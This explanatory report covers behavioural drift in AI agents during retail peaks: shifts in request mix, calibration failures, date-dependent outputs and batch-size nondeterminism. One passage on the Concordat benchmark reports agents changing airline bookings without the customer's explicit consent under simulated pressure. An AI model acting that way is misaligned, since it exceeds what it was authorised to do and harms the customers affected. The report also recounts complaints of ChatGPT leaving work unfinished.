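# Behavioural drift in AI agents during seasonal peaks, and how to monitor for it

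## What is behavioural drift, and what changes during a seasonal peak?

Behavioural drift is a measurable departure of an AI agent's outputs or actions from its baseline, the record of how the agent behaved in testing or on ordinary days. Drift can have any cause. An agent that stops granting a kind of refund it used to grant has drifted, whether someone edited its instructions, customers began asking for different things, or the order database it relies on slowed down. A seasonal peak is a predictable surge in work, such as the days around a tax deadline or Black Friday. Companies now use agents to answer customers, grant refunds and screen payments during peaks, usually after setting them up on much quieter days. No published study appears to follow a deployed agent through a peak, so most conclusions about drift during peaks rest on tests of language models, the history of older automated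 systems, and reasoning from how agents work.

### The agent and its baseline

In this report, an agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools, which are functions such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Its written instructions set out the company's rules, such as who may have a refund, what tone to take and what never to promise. Ordinary software passes the customer's message to the model, runs any tool called in the model's text output, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the model writes a reply.

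Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The model requests the order record and then the carrier's tracking data, compares both with the refund rule, and either requests a refund or hands the case to a human (an escalation). The surrounding software sets how long to wait for the carrier's reply and how much of the conversation the model receives. A change in any of these parts can change what the customer receives, even if the model stays the same.

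Calibrating an agent means adjusting it against cases with known answers. Staff take a few thousand past conversations and decide the right outcome for each. They then run the agent on those conversations and adjust its instructions and limits, such as the largest refund it may grant on its own, until the errors are tolerable. Staff calibrate the monitor in the same way. If between 9% and 11% of conversations end in escalation on ordinary days, an alarm set at 13% will rarely go off without cause.

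The baseline then records how often the calibrated agent refunds and escalates, which tools it calls and in what order, and how long its replies are. It also needs an error rate, which humans estimate by checking an audit sample of finished cases. A team can add a probe set, a fixed set of test requests with known correct outcomes that it repeatedly sends to the live system. Some mistakes take weeks to surface. For example, a fraudulent payment that the agent let through may come to light only when the cardholder disputes it. The time between a decision and the discovery of whether it was right is called label delay, and it leaves the most recent part of any baseline incomplete.

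Every baseline reflects the conditions on the days it was measured. Steady-state monitoring uses thresholds, samples and staffing chosen on the assumption that volume and request mix (each request type's share of the total) will stay near their usual values.

### How requests and right answers shift

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a system now receives, or the right answers to them, differ from those the company used to calibrate it. Let *x* be a request together with everything the agent can look up about it, and let *y* be the right outcome. The calibration cases have some joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which equals both P(*x*)P(*y*|*x*) and P(*y*)P(*x*|*y*). The forms of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes.

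A change in inputs, or covariate shift, means that P(*x*) changes while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. In December many more people ask whether a parcel will arrive by the 24th, or whether the receipt can leave out the price. The correct answers are the same as in June, but the agent's testers saw few such questions, so nobody knows how well it handles them.

Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(*y*), while the cases within each outcome look the same as before. Suppose 1% of refund claims are fraudulent in an ordinary week, and a certain pattern (new account, expensive item, claim within a day of delivery) appears in 60% of fraudulent claims and 2% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim with the pattern is fraudulent is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0198), or about 23%. If fraud rises to 3% of claims at the peak and the pattern stays as common within each group,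 that probability rises to about 48%. An agent that pays such claims because most of them are honest is now wrong about twice as often when it pays one.

A change in the right answer for a given input, P(*y*|*x*), is usually called concept shift. For example, a shop that normally accepts returns for 30 days may extend the period to the end of January for anything bought in November. If a customer asks to return a coat on day 40, the right answer is "no" in September but "yes" in December, and the agent can't tell which applies from the wording of the request.

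Each kind of change also needs a different remedy. If the inputs change, a team can give more weight to old test cases that resemble the new requests, provided it has enough of them. If the frequency of fraud changes, the team needs a new threshold. If the returns policy changes, the old test cases are useless until someone corrects their answers. A real peak is likely to bring all three changes in the same week.

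A seasonal peak comes back every year, so last year's record is the obvious baseline, and the past is a good guide to volume. Adobe, a software company that measures American online retail, forecast sales of $47.5 billion for the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday (the Monday after Black Friday), according to etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026). Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that the actual total was $48.6 billion, about 2% more.

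The makeup of that total had changed a good deal since 2025. On Cyber Monday, AI services sent American retail sites 91% more visits than a year before. Those visits led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits did, up from 17% more often in 2025. Shoppers' own AI agents had placed hardly any orders the previous autumn. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, the fraud-prevention company Forter saw 115 times as many of these orders as a year earlier, according to the Turkish news site COINTURK. The best sellers included the latest phones and watches, which no customer could have asked about the year before. The retailer may well have also replaced its agent's model since then, in which case last November's record describes a different agent.

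### Mix, machines and people

Within a few hours, a peak changes what customers ask for and the load on computers and staff. Explaining a drift requires separating the effects of these changes.

Adobe's sales data give an idea of how the mix of requests changes. Compared with average levels in October 2026, Cyber Monday sales rose by 320% for personal hygiene products, 301% for clothing basics, 129% for household cleaning items and only 69% for pet products. Shoppers also moved towards more expensive goods, with the most expensive items' share of units sold rising by 67% in electronics and 45% in tools and home improvement. The questions that reach a service agent may not follow sales closely, though an expensive television presumably prompts more questions about delivery slots and warranties than a bottle of shampoo. A changed mix can alter an agent's overall error rate even when the agent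 handles each type of request as before. This mix effect differs from a within-type change, in which the agent handles requests of the same type differently.

Load is the volume of work arriving per unit of time, relative to what the system can process. Infor.pl's *Black Friday 2026 i agent AI przy kasie* (2026) relays the account of Dynatrace, which sells system-monitoring tools and so has an interest in the subject. Traffic on its retail customers' sites on Black Friday 2025 was twice that of an ordinary Friday and came in shorter, sharper waves than in earlier years. Whole shops seldom went down. More often a single component failed, such as the search, basket, payment service or something run by an outside supplier. An agent may depend on several of these at once.

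The load on a component can also grow much faster than the number of visitors. If each of five layers of an application tries a failing call up to three times, one request can turn into 3⁵ = 243 calls to the database. Operators may respond to overload by switching to a fallback, which is a cheaper or simpler model or procedure. Heavy load can also slightly alter the model's own computation.

Firms can add servers for the season more easily than people. Dynatrace's product architect reckons that they raise computing capacity by 40% to 50% on average, but a reviewer needs training before judging a disputed refund. Retailers with physical shops also need staff there. *US shoppers spend billions on Black Friday while seeking wide-ranging deals* (Business Standard, 2026) cites a Sensormatic Solutions count of 250% more store visitors on Black Friday than on the Friday before. If tired reviewers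 hurry and overlook more mistakes, the recorded error rate falls while the true rate stays the same or rises.

Each kind of strain can occur without the others. A product recall on a quiet day sharply changes the mix of requests with little extra load, and losing half the servers overloads the rest even though customers' requests stay the same. *IC-Cache* (Yu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that handles request mix and load separately. The system gives a small language model good past answers as examples so that it can take over requests from a larger one. The component that chooses between the models responds to current load and separately learns from recent requests, because popular topics and traffic bursts change independently.

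### Drift that builds up over long interactions

"Agent drift" can also mean a progressive degradation of behaviour, decision quality and coordination over long sequences of interactions, as Rath (2026) defines it in *Agent Drift*. Rath uses "behavioral drift" for one type of agent drift, in which agents develop strategies they did not show at the start. The paper concerns multi-agent systems in which a router assigns tasks to specialist agents.

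Rath takes the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline and uses an Agent Stability Index to compare later interactions with it. The index is a weighted average of 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. Consistency of responses has a weight of 0.30, patterns of tool use and coordination between agents have 0.25 each, and a group that includes reply length, new kinds of error and human interventions has 0.20. Rath computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and counts an agent as drifting once it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

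All the paper's figures come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance, which used the behavioural characteristics of GPT-4 and two models of the Claude 3 generation. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting workflows completed 50.6% of their tasks, against 87.3% for stable ones. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about agents, so they cannot show how often real agents decay. Part of the comparison is also circular, because the index counts human interventions and the paper then reports more interventions in low-index workflows (0.98 per task against 0.31) as a consequence of drift. The paper's list of measures is more useful than its results, because a company can log tool choices, the order of calls and the length of replies without knowing whether any answer was right.

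Gradual drift depends on how long a history the agent has accumulated. A customer's conversation normally starts with no history and ends after about a dozen messages, so even a hundred thousand conversations in a day would not cause drift in Rath's sense unless the agent carries notes from one to the next. Surge-related drift depends on the date instead. It can appear in the first reply of a new conversation, and it should recede when requests, machines and staff return to normal.

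This suggests a simple check during a peak, which is to reset the agent. A reset, one of Rath's remedies, clears the accumulated context and restarts the agent from its original instructions. If that fixes the fault, long histories probably caused it, but if new conversations go wrong in the same way, the cause is something else. The two kinds of drift can still occur together, for instance when a complaint about a late parcel runs to sixty messages over three days.

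### How large the surges are

American consumers spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday 2026, according to Adobe, about 3.4 times the $3.8 billion reported for the Friday before. The lower figure is second-hand, from COINTURK, which attributes it to Adobe. It is consistent with Adobe data reported by etailment, which show spending of $82.5 billion over the first 22 days of November, an average of $3.75 billion a day. Spending was above $3 billion on every one of those days and above $4 billion on only two.

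Daily totals hide the busiest hours. Between eight and ten in the evening on Cyber Monday, shoppers spent roughly $17.5 million a minute, about 1.6 times that day's average and 6.7 times the average for early November. The second ratio slightly overstates the surge because it compares evening hours with whole days. Spending is also an imperfect measure of workload. Dynatrace reported a doubling of traffic, a much smaller surge than the one in Adobe's spending data, though its figure covers a different year and different shops.

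Purchases by shoppers' AI agents grew more modestly. Stripe, a payments company, tracks those that go through its digital wallet, Link. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) reports Stripe's comparison of the same two Fridays, in which spending rose 95%, purchases 71% and users 49%. Some of that growth was already under way before the peak. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily agent spending through Link had doubled in the month to mid-November. That pace adds about 18% in a week, so the season itself accounts for a factor of perhaps 1.65 in spending.

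Agent spending is tiny so far. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, while Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025. Link carries only some of Stripe's agent transactions, and Stripe is only one network. The mix of agent spending still changed, with retail goods taking twice their average October share.

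The load on computers that run language models varies far more on ordinary days. Yu and colleagues analysed a record of requests to models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and found peak loads up to 25 times those of quiet periods, with spikes that built up within minutes. This ratio does not measure seasonal change. A retailer that rents its model from such a service shares the machines with other customers, whose demand may peak at the same time as its own.

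### A retailer for the arithmetic

A hypothetical online retailer's agent handles 20,000 conversations on an ordinary day and 100,000 on its busiest day. The factor of five is an assumption, and no published count of service conversations supports it. It is higher than the factor of 3.4 for American online spending because a rushed buyer may write before ordering, after ordering, and again when the parcel is late. Spread evenly over 24 hours, these totals are about 14 new conversations a minute on the ordinary day and 69 on the busiest. If conversations were concentrated in the evening as Cyber Monday's spending was, the busiest hours would bring about 110 a minute.

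The agent escalates 10% of its conversations. If that share holds, 2,000 cases a day reach the human staff in an ordinary week and 10,000 at the peak. Auditors also check a sample of 1,000 finished conversations a day. The sample doesn't grow at the peak, because its size depends on how many auditors the retailer employs, so they check one conversation in 20 on an ordinary day and one in 100 on the busiest.

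## How can behaviour change when the agent itself has not?

An agent's overall error rate can rise because request types with higher error rates make up a larger share of the total (a mix effect), because the error rate within a type rises (a within-type change), or both. Simple algebra separates the two. Even a within-type change can happen without a new model or new instructions, because the requests within a type can become harder or the right answers to them can change.

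### Splitting a change in the error rate

Let *w* be the share of requests that belong to one type and *r* the agent's error rate on that type. The overall error rate is Σ*wr*, the sum of *w* times *r* over all types. At the peak the shares become *w*′ and the error rates *r*′. Now consider Σ*w*′*r*, the rate the agent would have if the mix changed but its handling of each type did not. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives

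Σ*w*′*r*′ − Σ*wr* = Σ(*w*′ − *w*)*r* + Σ*w*′(*r*′ − *r*)

The first sum on the right is the mix effect and the second is the within-type change. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in 1955, and economists later used it to study wage gaps. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) builds on the same idea to explain why a machine-learning model performs worse in one setting than in another.

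Suppose the hypothetical retailer's agent receives only order-status questions and refund exceptions, which are refund requests that the ordinary rules don't settle. It gets 1% of the order-status questions wrong and 8% of the refund exceptions. Order-status questions make up 90% of requests on an ordinary day and 60% on the busiest day, and refund exceptions make up the rest.

| | Ordinary day | Busiest day |
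|---|---|---|
| Order-status questions | 18,000 | 60,000 |
| Errors on these (1%) | 180 | 600 |
| Refund exceptions | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Errors on these (8%) | 160 | 3,200 |
| All errors | 340 | 3,800 |
| Overall error rate | 1.7% | 3.8% |

The change in mix adds (0.6 − 0.9) × 1% + (0.4 − 0.1) × 8%, or 2.1 percentage points, to the error rate, which accounts for the whole rise. With five times the volume, the number of errors grows about elevenfold, although the agent is no less accurate on either type.

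A real peak could instead shift the mix towards easy requests. If most December customers only want to know where their parcel is, the overall error rate falls, which can hide a fault. If 97% of requests were parcel queries and 3% were refund exceptions, the agent's error rate on refund exceptions could rise from 8% to 20% and the overall rate would still be only 1.57%, lower than on an ordinary day.

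When the mix and the error rates both change, the amount attributed to each depends on which change is calculated first. Suppose the mix moves to 60/40 and the error rate on refund exceptions rises from 8% to 10%. The overall rate is then 4.6%, a rise of 2.9 points. The formula above attributes 2.1 points to the mix and 0.8 to worse handling. Changing the error rates first and the mix second gives 2.7 and 0.2. The results differ because both changes affect the extra refund exceptions. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) handles several simultaneous shifts with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages over every possible order. Here that gives 2.4 points for the mix and 0.5 for worse handling.

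The result also depends on how finely the company sorts its requests. Suppose half the refund exceptions concern damaged goods, with a 4% error rate, and half concern gifts without a receipt, with a 12% error rate. If gifts grow to three quarters of the category, its error rate rises from 8% to 10% with no change in how the agent handles either kind. The rise looks like a within-type change if the company counts all refund exceptions together, but splitting them into the two kinds shows that it is a mix effect. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes statistical tests to identify subgroups with a large loss of performance and then check whether changed inputs or changed outcomes explain it.

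Some requests at the peak have no earlier counterpart, such as questions about a phone that went on sale in November, so the baseline has no *r* for them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares old and new error rates on a shared set of inputs, and attributes the rest of the change in error rate to differences between that set and each period's actual inputs. Errors on questions about the new phone would count towards the change in inputs. That seems right, since there is no evidence that the agent used to handle such questions better.

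### Does a pure mix effect count as drift?

Whether an agent has drifted depends on what its baseline contains. If the baseline is a single overall error rate of 1.7%, a rise to 3.8% counts as drift. If the baseline lists separate error rates of 1% for one type of task and 8% for another, the same rise can occur with both rates unchanged, because the second type has grown from 10% to 40% of the agent's tasks.

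There is a good case for counting this change as drift, because the retailer's customers receive 3,460 more wrong answers a day and somebody has to correct them. The company also accepted an 8% error rate on refund exceptions when that meant 160 mistakes a day, and it might not have accepted that rate if it had meant 3,200.

A customer with a refund exception is still no more likely to get a wrong answer than in June, so restarting the agent or going back to an earlier model would fix nothing. A similar confusion arose in 2023 over claims that GPT-4 had got worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes a chatbot's capabilities from its behaviour, because a model may have a capability and not display it in response to a particular prompt. Different prompts can therefore produce different behaviour even when the model's capabilities are the same.

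It makes most sense to count a mix effect as drift but report it separately. If a rise of 2.1 points comes from a change in the mix of conversations, more people are needed to handle refund exceptions, whereas if the same rise occurs within one type of conversation, someone needs to find out what went wrong. A monitor can separate the two only if it records the type of each conversation.

### When requests of the same type get harder

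Holiday policies can cause much larger changes than a shift in the mix. Suppose the retailer extends its returns period, a quarter of refund exceptions now depend on the extension, and nobody updates the agent's instructions. If the agent wrongly refuses all of these and still gets 8% of the others wrong, its error rate on refund exceptions is 31%. The overall error rate rises to 13%, with 9.2 points of the rise coming from within-type change and 2.1 from the shift in the mix.

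Updating the policy solves only part of the problem, because an agent that has read the new returns policy may still skip a step in it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with a business customer whose service had failed. Company policy was to offer a 30-day extension first and, if the customer declined, a 50% service credit. The test customer declined the extension and asked for a refund. The paper compared three ways of giving the agent its tools and instructions, running 30 trials of each. The agent retrieved the current policy in every trial, but it recorded the required credit step in only 20, 14 and 20 trials out of 30, respectively.

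Newer models make this kind of mistake. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 72% on tasks governed by a written company policy. The model made errors both on requests it should have refused and on requests it should have carried out after certain checks.

Sometimes the policy is at fault. *PolicyBank* (2026) examined customer-service tasks that four models from Google and Anthropic consistently failed, and identified the failures caused by gaps in the written rules. One airline rule allowed compensation for a delayed flight if the customer complained about the delay and wanted to change or cancel the booking. Test customers also raised the delay after switching from another topic, or complained and then declined to change anything. A retailer that writes its holiday rules in a hurry will probably leave similar gaps, and switching models may not help if several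 models fail on the same wording.

Customers may also word requests differently when they are in a hurry. *Concordat* (2026) used the airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The agent had to get an explicit yes before changing a booking. The researchers told the simulated customers to push back the first time it asked, with words such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again. In one run with Claude Haiku 5.5 and one with the older GPT-4.1, they checked 49 changes made without an explicit yes in the customer's latest message. In two of these, the customer had at least said "go ahead". The count doesn't show how many of the changes the pressure caused, but to get a correct result, the agent had to resist a customer who wanted it to hurry.

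Another difficulty is that nobody knows the agent's error rate on requests that are rare on ordinary days. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns a gift card that won't work. The retailer's auditors will see about one in their daily sample of 1,000, or 30 in a month. If the agent got three of those 30 wrong, its estimated error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. If gift cards then make up 5% of conversations on the busiest day, the baseline only narrows the expected number of mistakes on them to somewhere between 100 and 1,300. An apparent within-type change at the peak may just be the first accurate measurement of the error rate.

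### Confidence scores that stop matching accuracy

Many automated systems attach a confidence score to each decision and act alone only when the score is high enough. This is safe if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of decisions with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group decisions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

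When fraud becomes more common, such scores are too low. Suppose the retailer's system gives each refund claim a calibrated probability of fraud and pays any claim that scores 5% or less. If fraud then rises from 1% to 3% of claims, as in the earlier example of label shift, every claim's odds of being fraudulent rise by the same factor, (3/97) ÷ (1/99), or about 3.06. A claim that scores 5%, which the system still pays, now has a 14% chance of being fraudulent, and one that scores 50% has a 75% chance.

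*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classification models, gives the equivalent correction, which adds a constant to the log-odds. In its worked example, the share of positive cases rises to 35%, and the old scores become underconfident. To apply the correction, the retailer would first need to know the new fraud rate, but labels can arrive too late to calculate it before the season ends.

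Unfamiliar inputs often make a model overconfident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on data unlike the data used to adjust it. When the model's confidence was medium or high, it was right much less often than its scores implied. Temperature scaling, a common remedy that divides the model's raw scores by a single fitted number, removed only part of the gap, and the paper's own training method did better.

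*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse under shifted data even where accuracy partly holds up. An audit that checks only whether answers are right could therefore miss the decline in calibration.

Methods that work well on familiar data can also fail on new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested ways of estimating confidence when the language or subject of the questions changed. Across eight experiments with different groups of languages, its main method had an average calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities. But another version, which had scored well on familiar data, did worse than the word probabilities when the kind of maths problem changed.

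*CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on maths problems and then tested them on science and trivia questions. Its method had lower calibration error than the best method that used a single confidence estimate on two of the three new question sets, for both a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model, but some miscalibration remained.

The step from maths to trivia is much bigger than the step from June's refund requests to December's, so these experiments are a poor guide to how large the effect would be for a retailer. Fraud and clinical systems in real use are a better guide. The experiments do show why a retailer shouldn't rely on the agent to escalate unfamiliar cases. An overconfident agent escalates too few cases and keeps some of those it understands least.

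### The date as an input

Chat templates, the code that formats a conversation for a language model, often insert the current date above the company's instructions. The model's input then changes every day, even if customers ask the same questions.

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was leaving code unfinished. OpenAI had not updated the model since 11 November, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December.

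Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal-data company, gave GPT-4 Turbo one programming task with two sets of instructions, one placing the conversation in May and the other in December. He collected 477 replies for each month. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5% (t-test, *p* < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷). Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* described the holiday explanation as unproven. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that December training text might be less detailed, but that the difference was small and could be due to chance.

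Attempts to repeat the result failed. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that reply lengths don't follow the normal distribution that a t-test assumes. He used a more suitable test and found no significant difference. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, an undated web page and a weak source, describes a replication attempt that used 80 replies for each month and found a *p*-value of about 0.089.

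Neither result is conclusive. With 477 replies in each group, a t-test remains reliable even when the data depart considerably from a normal distribution. Lynch's figures also imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which a test with 80 replies in each group would detect only slightly more than half the time.

The bigger weakness in the original test is that it used one task and two months. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date given to six open models and found that answer length changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. So a 5% difference between two dates on one task may have nothing to do with holidays.

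In January 2024 OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo, announcing it in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). The company said the new version would leave fewer tasks unfinished but gave no details of what it had fixed, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so the episode is mainly of historical interest.

Later, much more thorough tests support a different conclusion. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with every date in 2024, using questions whose answers don't depend on the date. A model's accuracy differed between its best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on maths problems. Random variation alone would make these gaps fairly large, because they compare the extremes of a whole year of dates. On the multiple-choice tests, accuracy had no consistent trend over the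 year, and a date that helped one model was as likely as not to hurt another. The paper also tested GPT-5.1, a commercial model, from 3 to 9 December 2025, and its accuracy varied by up to 4 points over the week.

Overall accuracy understates how many individual answers change. Zahran and colleagues compared pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026. In the median case, 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only 2.3 points because most switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of requests the computer processed together.

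The two Llama models showed a seasonal pattern. In the smaller model, January dates altered the output five times as much as a typical date, and December dates about twice as much. However, the comparison date was in July, and the Llama template gives December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Either fact, rather than laziness, could explain why the winter months stand out. No date between 2024 and 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models.

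The answers that change with the date tend to be those the model is less sure of. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the smaller Llama 3.1 model averaged 84% confidence in answers that stayed the same all year and 42% in those that changed. By the same pattern, a retailer's agent would be more likely to change its answers on disputed refunds than on opening hours.

Rewording the instructions had about the same effect on that model's accuracy as changing the date. Adding a paragraph about holiday returns could therefore change a few borderline answers on unrelated subjects.

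Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date or keeping it constant in benchmark tests. A retailer can't do that with an agent that handles returns, because the agent needs the current date to work out whether a customer is still within the extended return period.

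## Does heavy load change a model's answers?

Heavy load changes some of a model's answers because it changes how the server groups requests, which affects how it rounds its sums. In experiments, these rounding differences altered many replies but did not consistently lower average accuracy. Answers may change more if the operator handles the load by switching to a smaller model, coarser arithmetic or shorter replies. Outsiders can't easily tell whether commercial providers do this at busy times. A three-month study of GPT-4o provides only weak evidence of daily and weekly patterns in the model's accuracy.

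All of these effects come from running the model itself. A slow order database can also change what an agent does, but only by changing the information the model receives.

### From a busy server to a different word

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. Many services pick partly at random, so identical requests can get different replies. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The same request should then always produce the same reply, but on nearly all hosted services the replies still sometimes differ.

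The explanation begins with batching. Loading a model's weights from memory takes time, so a server processes several requests together, as a batch, and uses each load for all of them. A retailer's agent may share a batch with one or two other requests at four in the morning, and with dozens on the evening of Cyber Monday.

Batch size matters because it can change the order in which a computer adds numbers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a different order can give a different total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds up to 1,010.

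A model's scores depend on many such sums, which a graphics chip divides among its cores. When the batch is large, it has enough requests to keep every core busy, so each core can add up a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits one sum across several cores and then combines their partial totals. That changes the order of addition and sometimes the last digits of the result.

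Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identified changes in batch size, which varies with server load, as the main reason hosted models give varying replies at temperature zero. The company ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got an identical result each time, which is evidence against the explanation many engineers had favoured, that a chip's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. But the result for a single row of numbers changed when the company processed it as part of a larger batch instead of alone. Customers can't see how many other people are using the server, so the variation looks random to them. Nothing from other customers' messages leaks into the reply.

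LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this explanation. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, added a mode that keeps the order of addition fixed.

A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, because the top-scoring token is well ahead of the next. If two tokens are almost tied, though, it can reverse their order, and the model then continues the reply from a different word. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

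Both versions of that sentence are true. For a retailer's agent, however, one of the two tokens might begin a call to the refund tool and the other a call that hands the case to a human. A rounding difference could then decide whether the customer gets the money at once, but only if the model gave the two tokens nearly equal probability.

### Different replies, similar accuracy

The chance of a change at any one token is small. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, recorded a very small open model's top-scoring next token at 32,640 points in ordinary text. Processing the passages in batches of 32 instead of alone changed that token at 62 points, or 0.19%. Running the passages alone a second time changed nothing. All 62 changes occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of the points.

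These small chances add up over a whole reply. If each token has a probability *p* of changing and the reply has *n* tokens, the chance of at least one change is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming the changes are independent. A later test on school maths problems used a less precise number format. About 0.65% of tokens changed, and replies averaged 119 tokens. The formula gives a 54% chance that a reply of that length differs, and 53.8% of replies did. At the same rate, 86% of 300-token replies would differ.

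Many of these differences are only in wording. Some change an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as in the tests by Zahran and colleagues, but these changes can cancel each other out.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) counted the switches in both directions for a related technique called prefix caching. Many requests to the same agent begin with the same text, such as the company's instructions, so a server can save time by storing its calculations for that text. This also changes how the server does the arithmetic. Verma ran three open models on five sets of 200 maths questions, with the cache on and off. Depending on the model, 34% to 47% of replies differed in text between the two settings. Average accuracy moved by −0.1, 0 and +0.9 points, less than the usual variation from one set of questions to another.

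For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of answers changed from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. If the same rates applied to the hypothetical retailer's 100,000 conversations on its busiest day, 1,500 customers would get a wrong answer instead of a right one, and 1,400 would get the reverse. The overall error rate would barely change, but a customer who asked the same question twice might get two different decisions.

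Verma's own test of batch size is much more limited, since it used a single prompt and did not measure accuracy. Qwen3-8B's reply changed from token 58 onward in a batch of eight, but not in batches of 32 or 128. When Verma repeated the test, that model's reply did not change at all. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, gave three or four different replies across the batch settings. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts. A rounding difference might change which parts a token goes through, but Verma did not record this. The two models also differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

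In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report the largest published differences. They ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a maths competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The length of its reply to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

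The 9-point standard deviation measures how widely the scores scatter, not whether accuracy falls under load. It would be just as large if the busiest set-up had scored highest. The set-ups also differed in the type of graphics chip (two types) and the number of chips (two or four), as well as in batch size (8, 16 or 32), so the scatter can't be attributed to load alone. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is less than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

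Yuan and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring average quality. They let the models pick tokens partly at random, collected 64 answers to each competition problem, and compared average accuracy across six combinations of batch size and chip count. The standard deviation of those averages was below 0.9 points for every model. With 1,920 answers per average, random choice alone could produce about that much spread, so the test gives no sign that batch size affects average accuracy.

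There is also no good evidence that bigger batches disturb a model more. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more in small batches, which are typical of quiet hours. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical size of the disturbance differed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 had exactly the same effect, probably because the software added the numbers in the same order for all three. On such a server, a rise in batch size from 16 to 64 could leave every answer unchanged. Both studies used small models on a few types of chip, so other systems may behave differently.

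Models that don't reason at length gave more stable replies. On the same competition, the two such models that Yuan and colleagues tested had standard deviations of about 2 points in accuracy and 120 to 210 tokens in length. A rounding difference has more chances to change a refund decision when an agent writes a long chain of reasoning first than when it answers in two sentences.

### What repeatable answers cost

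An operator can remove the effect of batch size by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. At those speeds, a server can handle 38% to 53% fewer requests in the same time, which is a serious drawback on the busiest day of the year.

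More precise arithmetic also makes replies more consistent. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, replies differed on more than 90% of maths problems with 16-bit arithmetic, but on only 2.2% with 32-bit. Using 32 bits throughout doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise is to store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and is nearly as stable.

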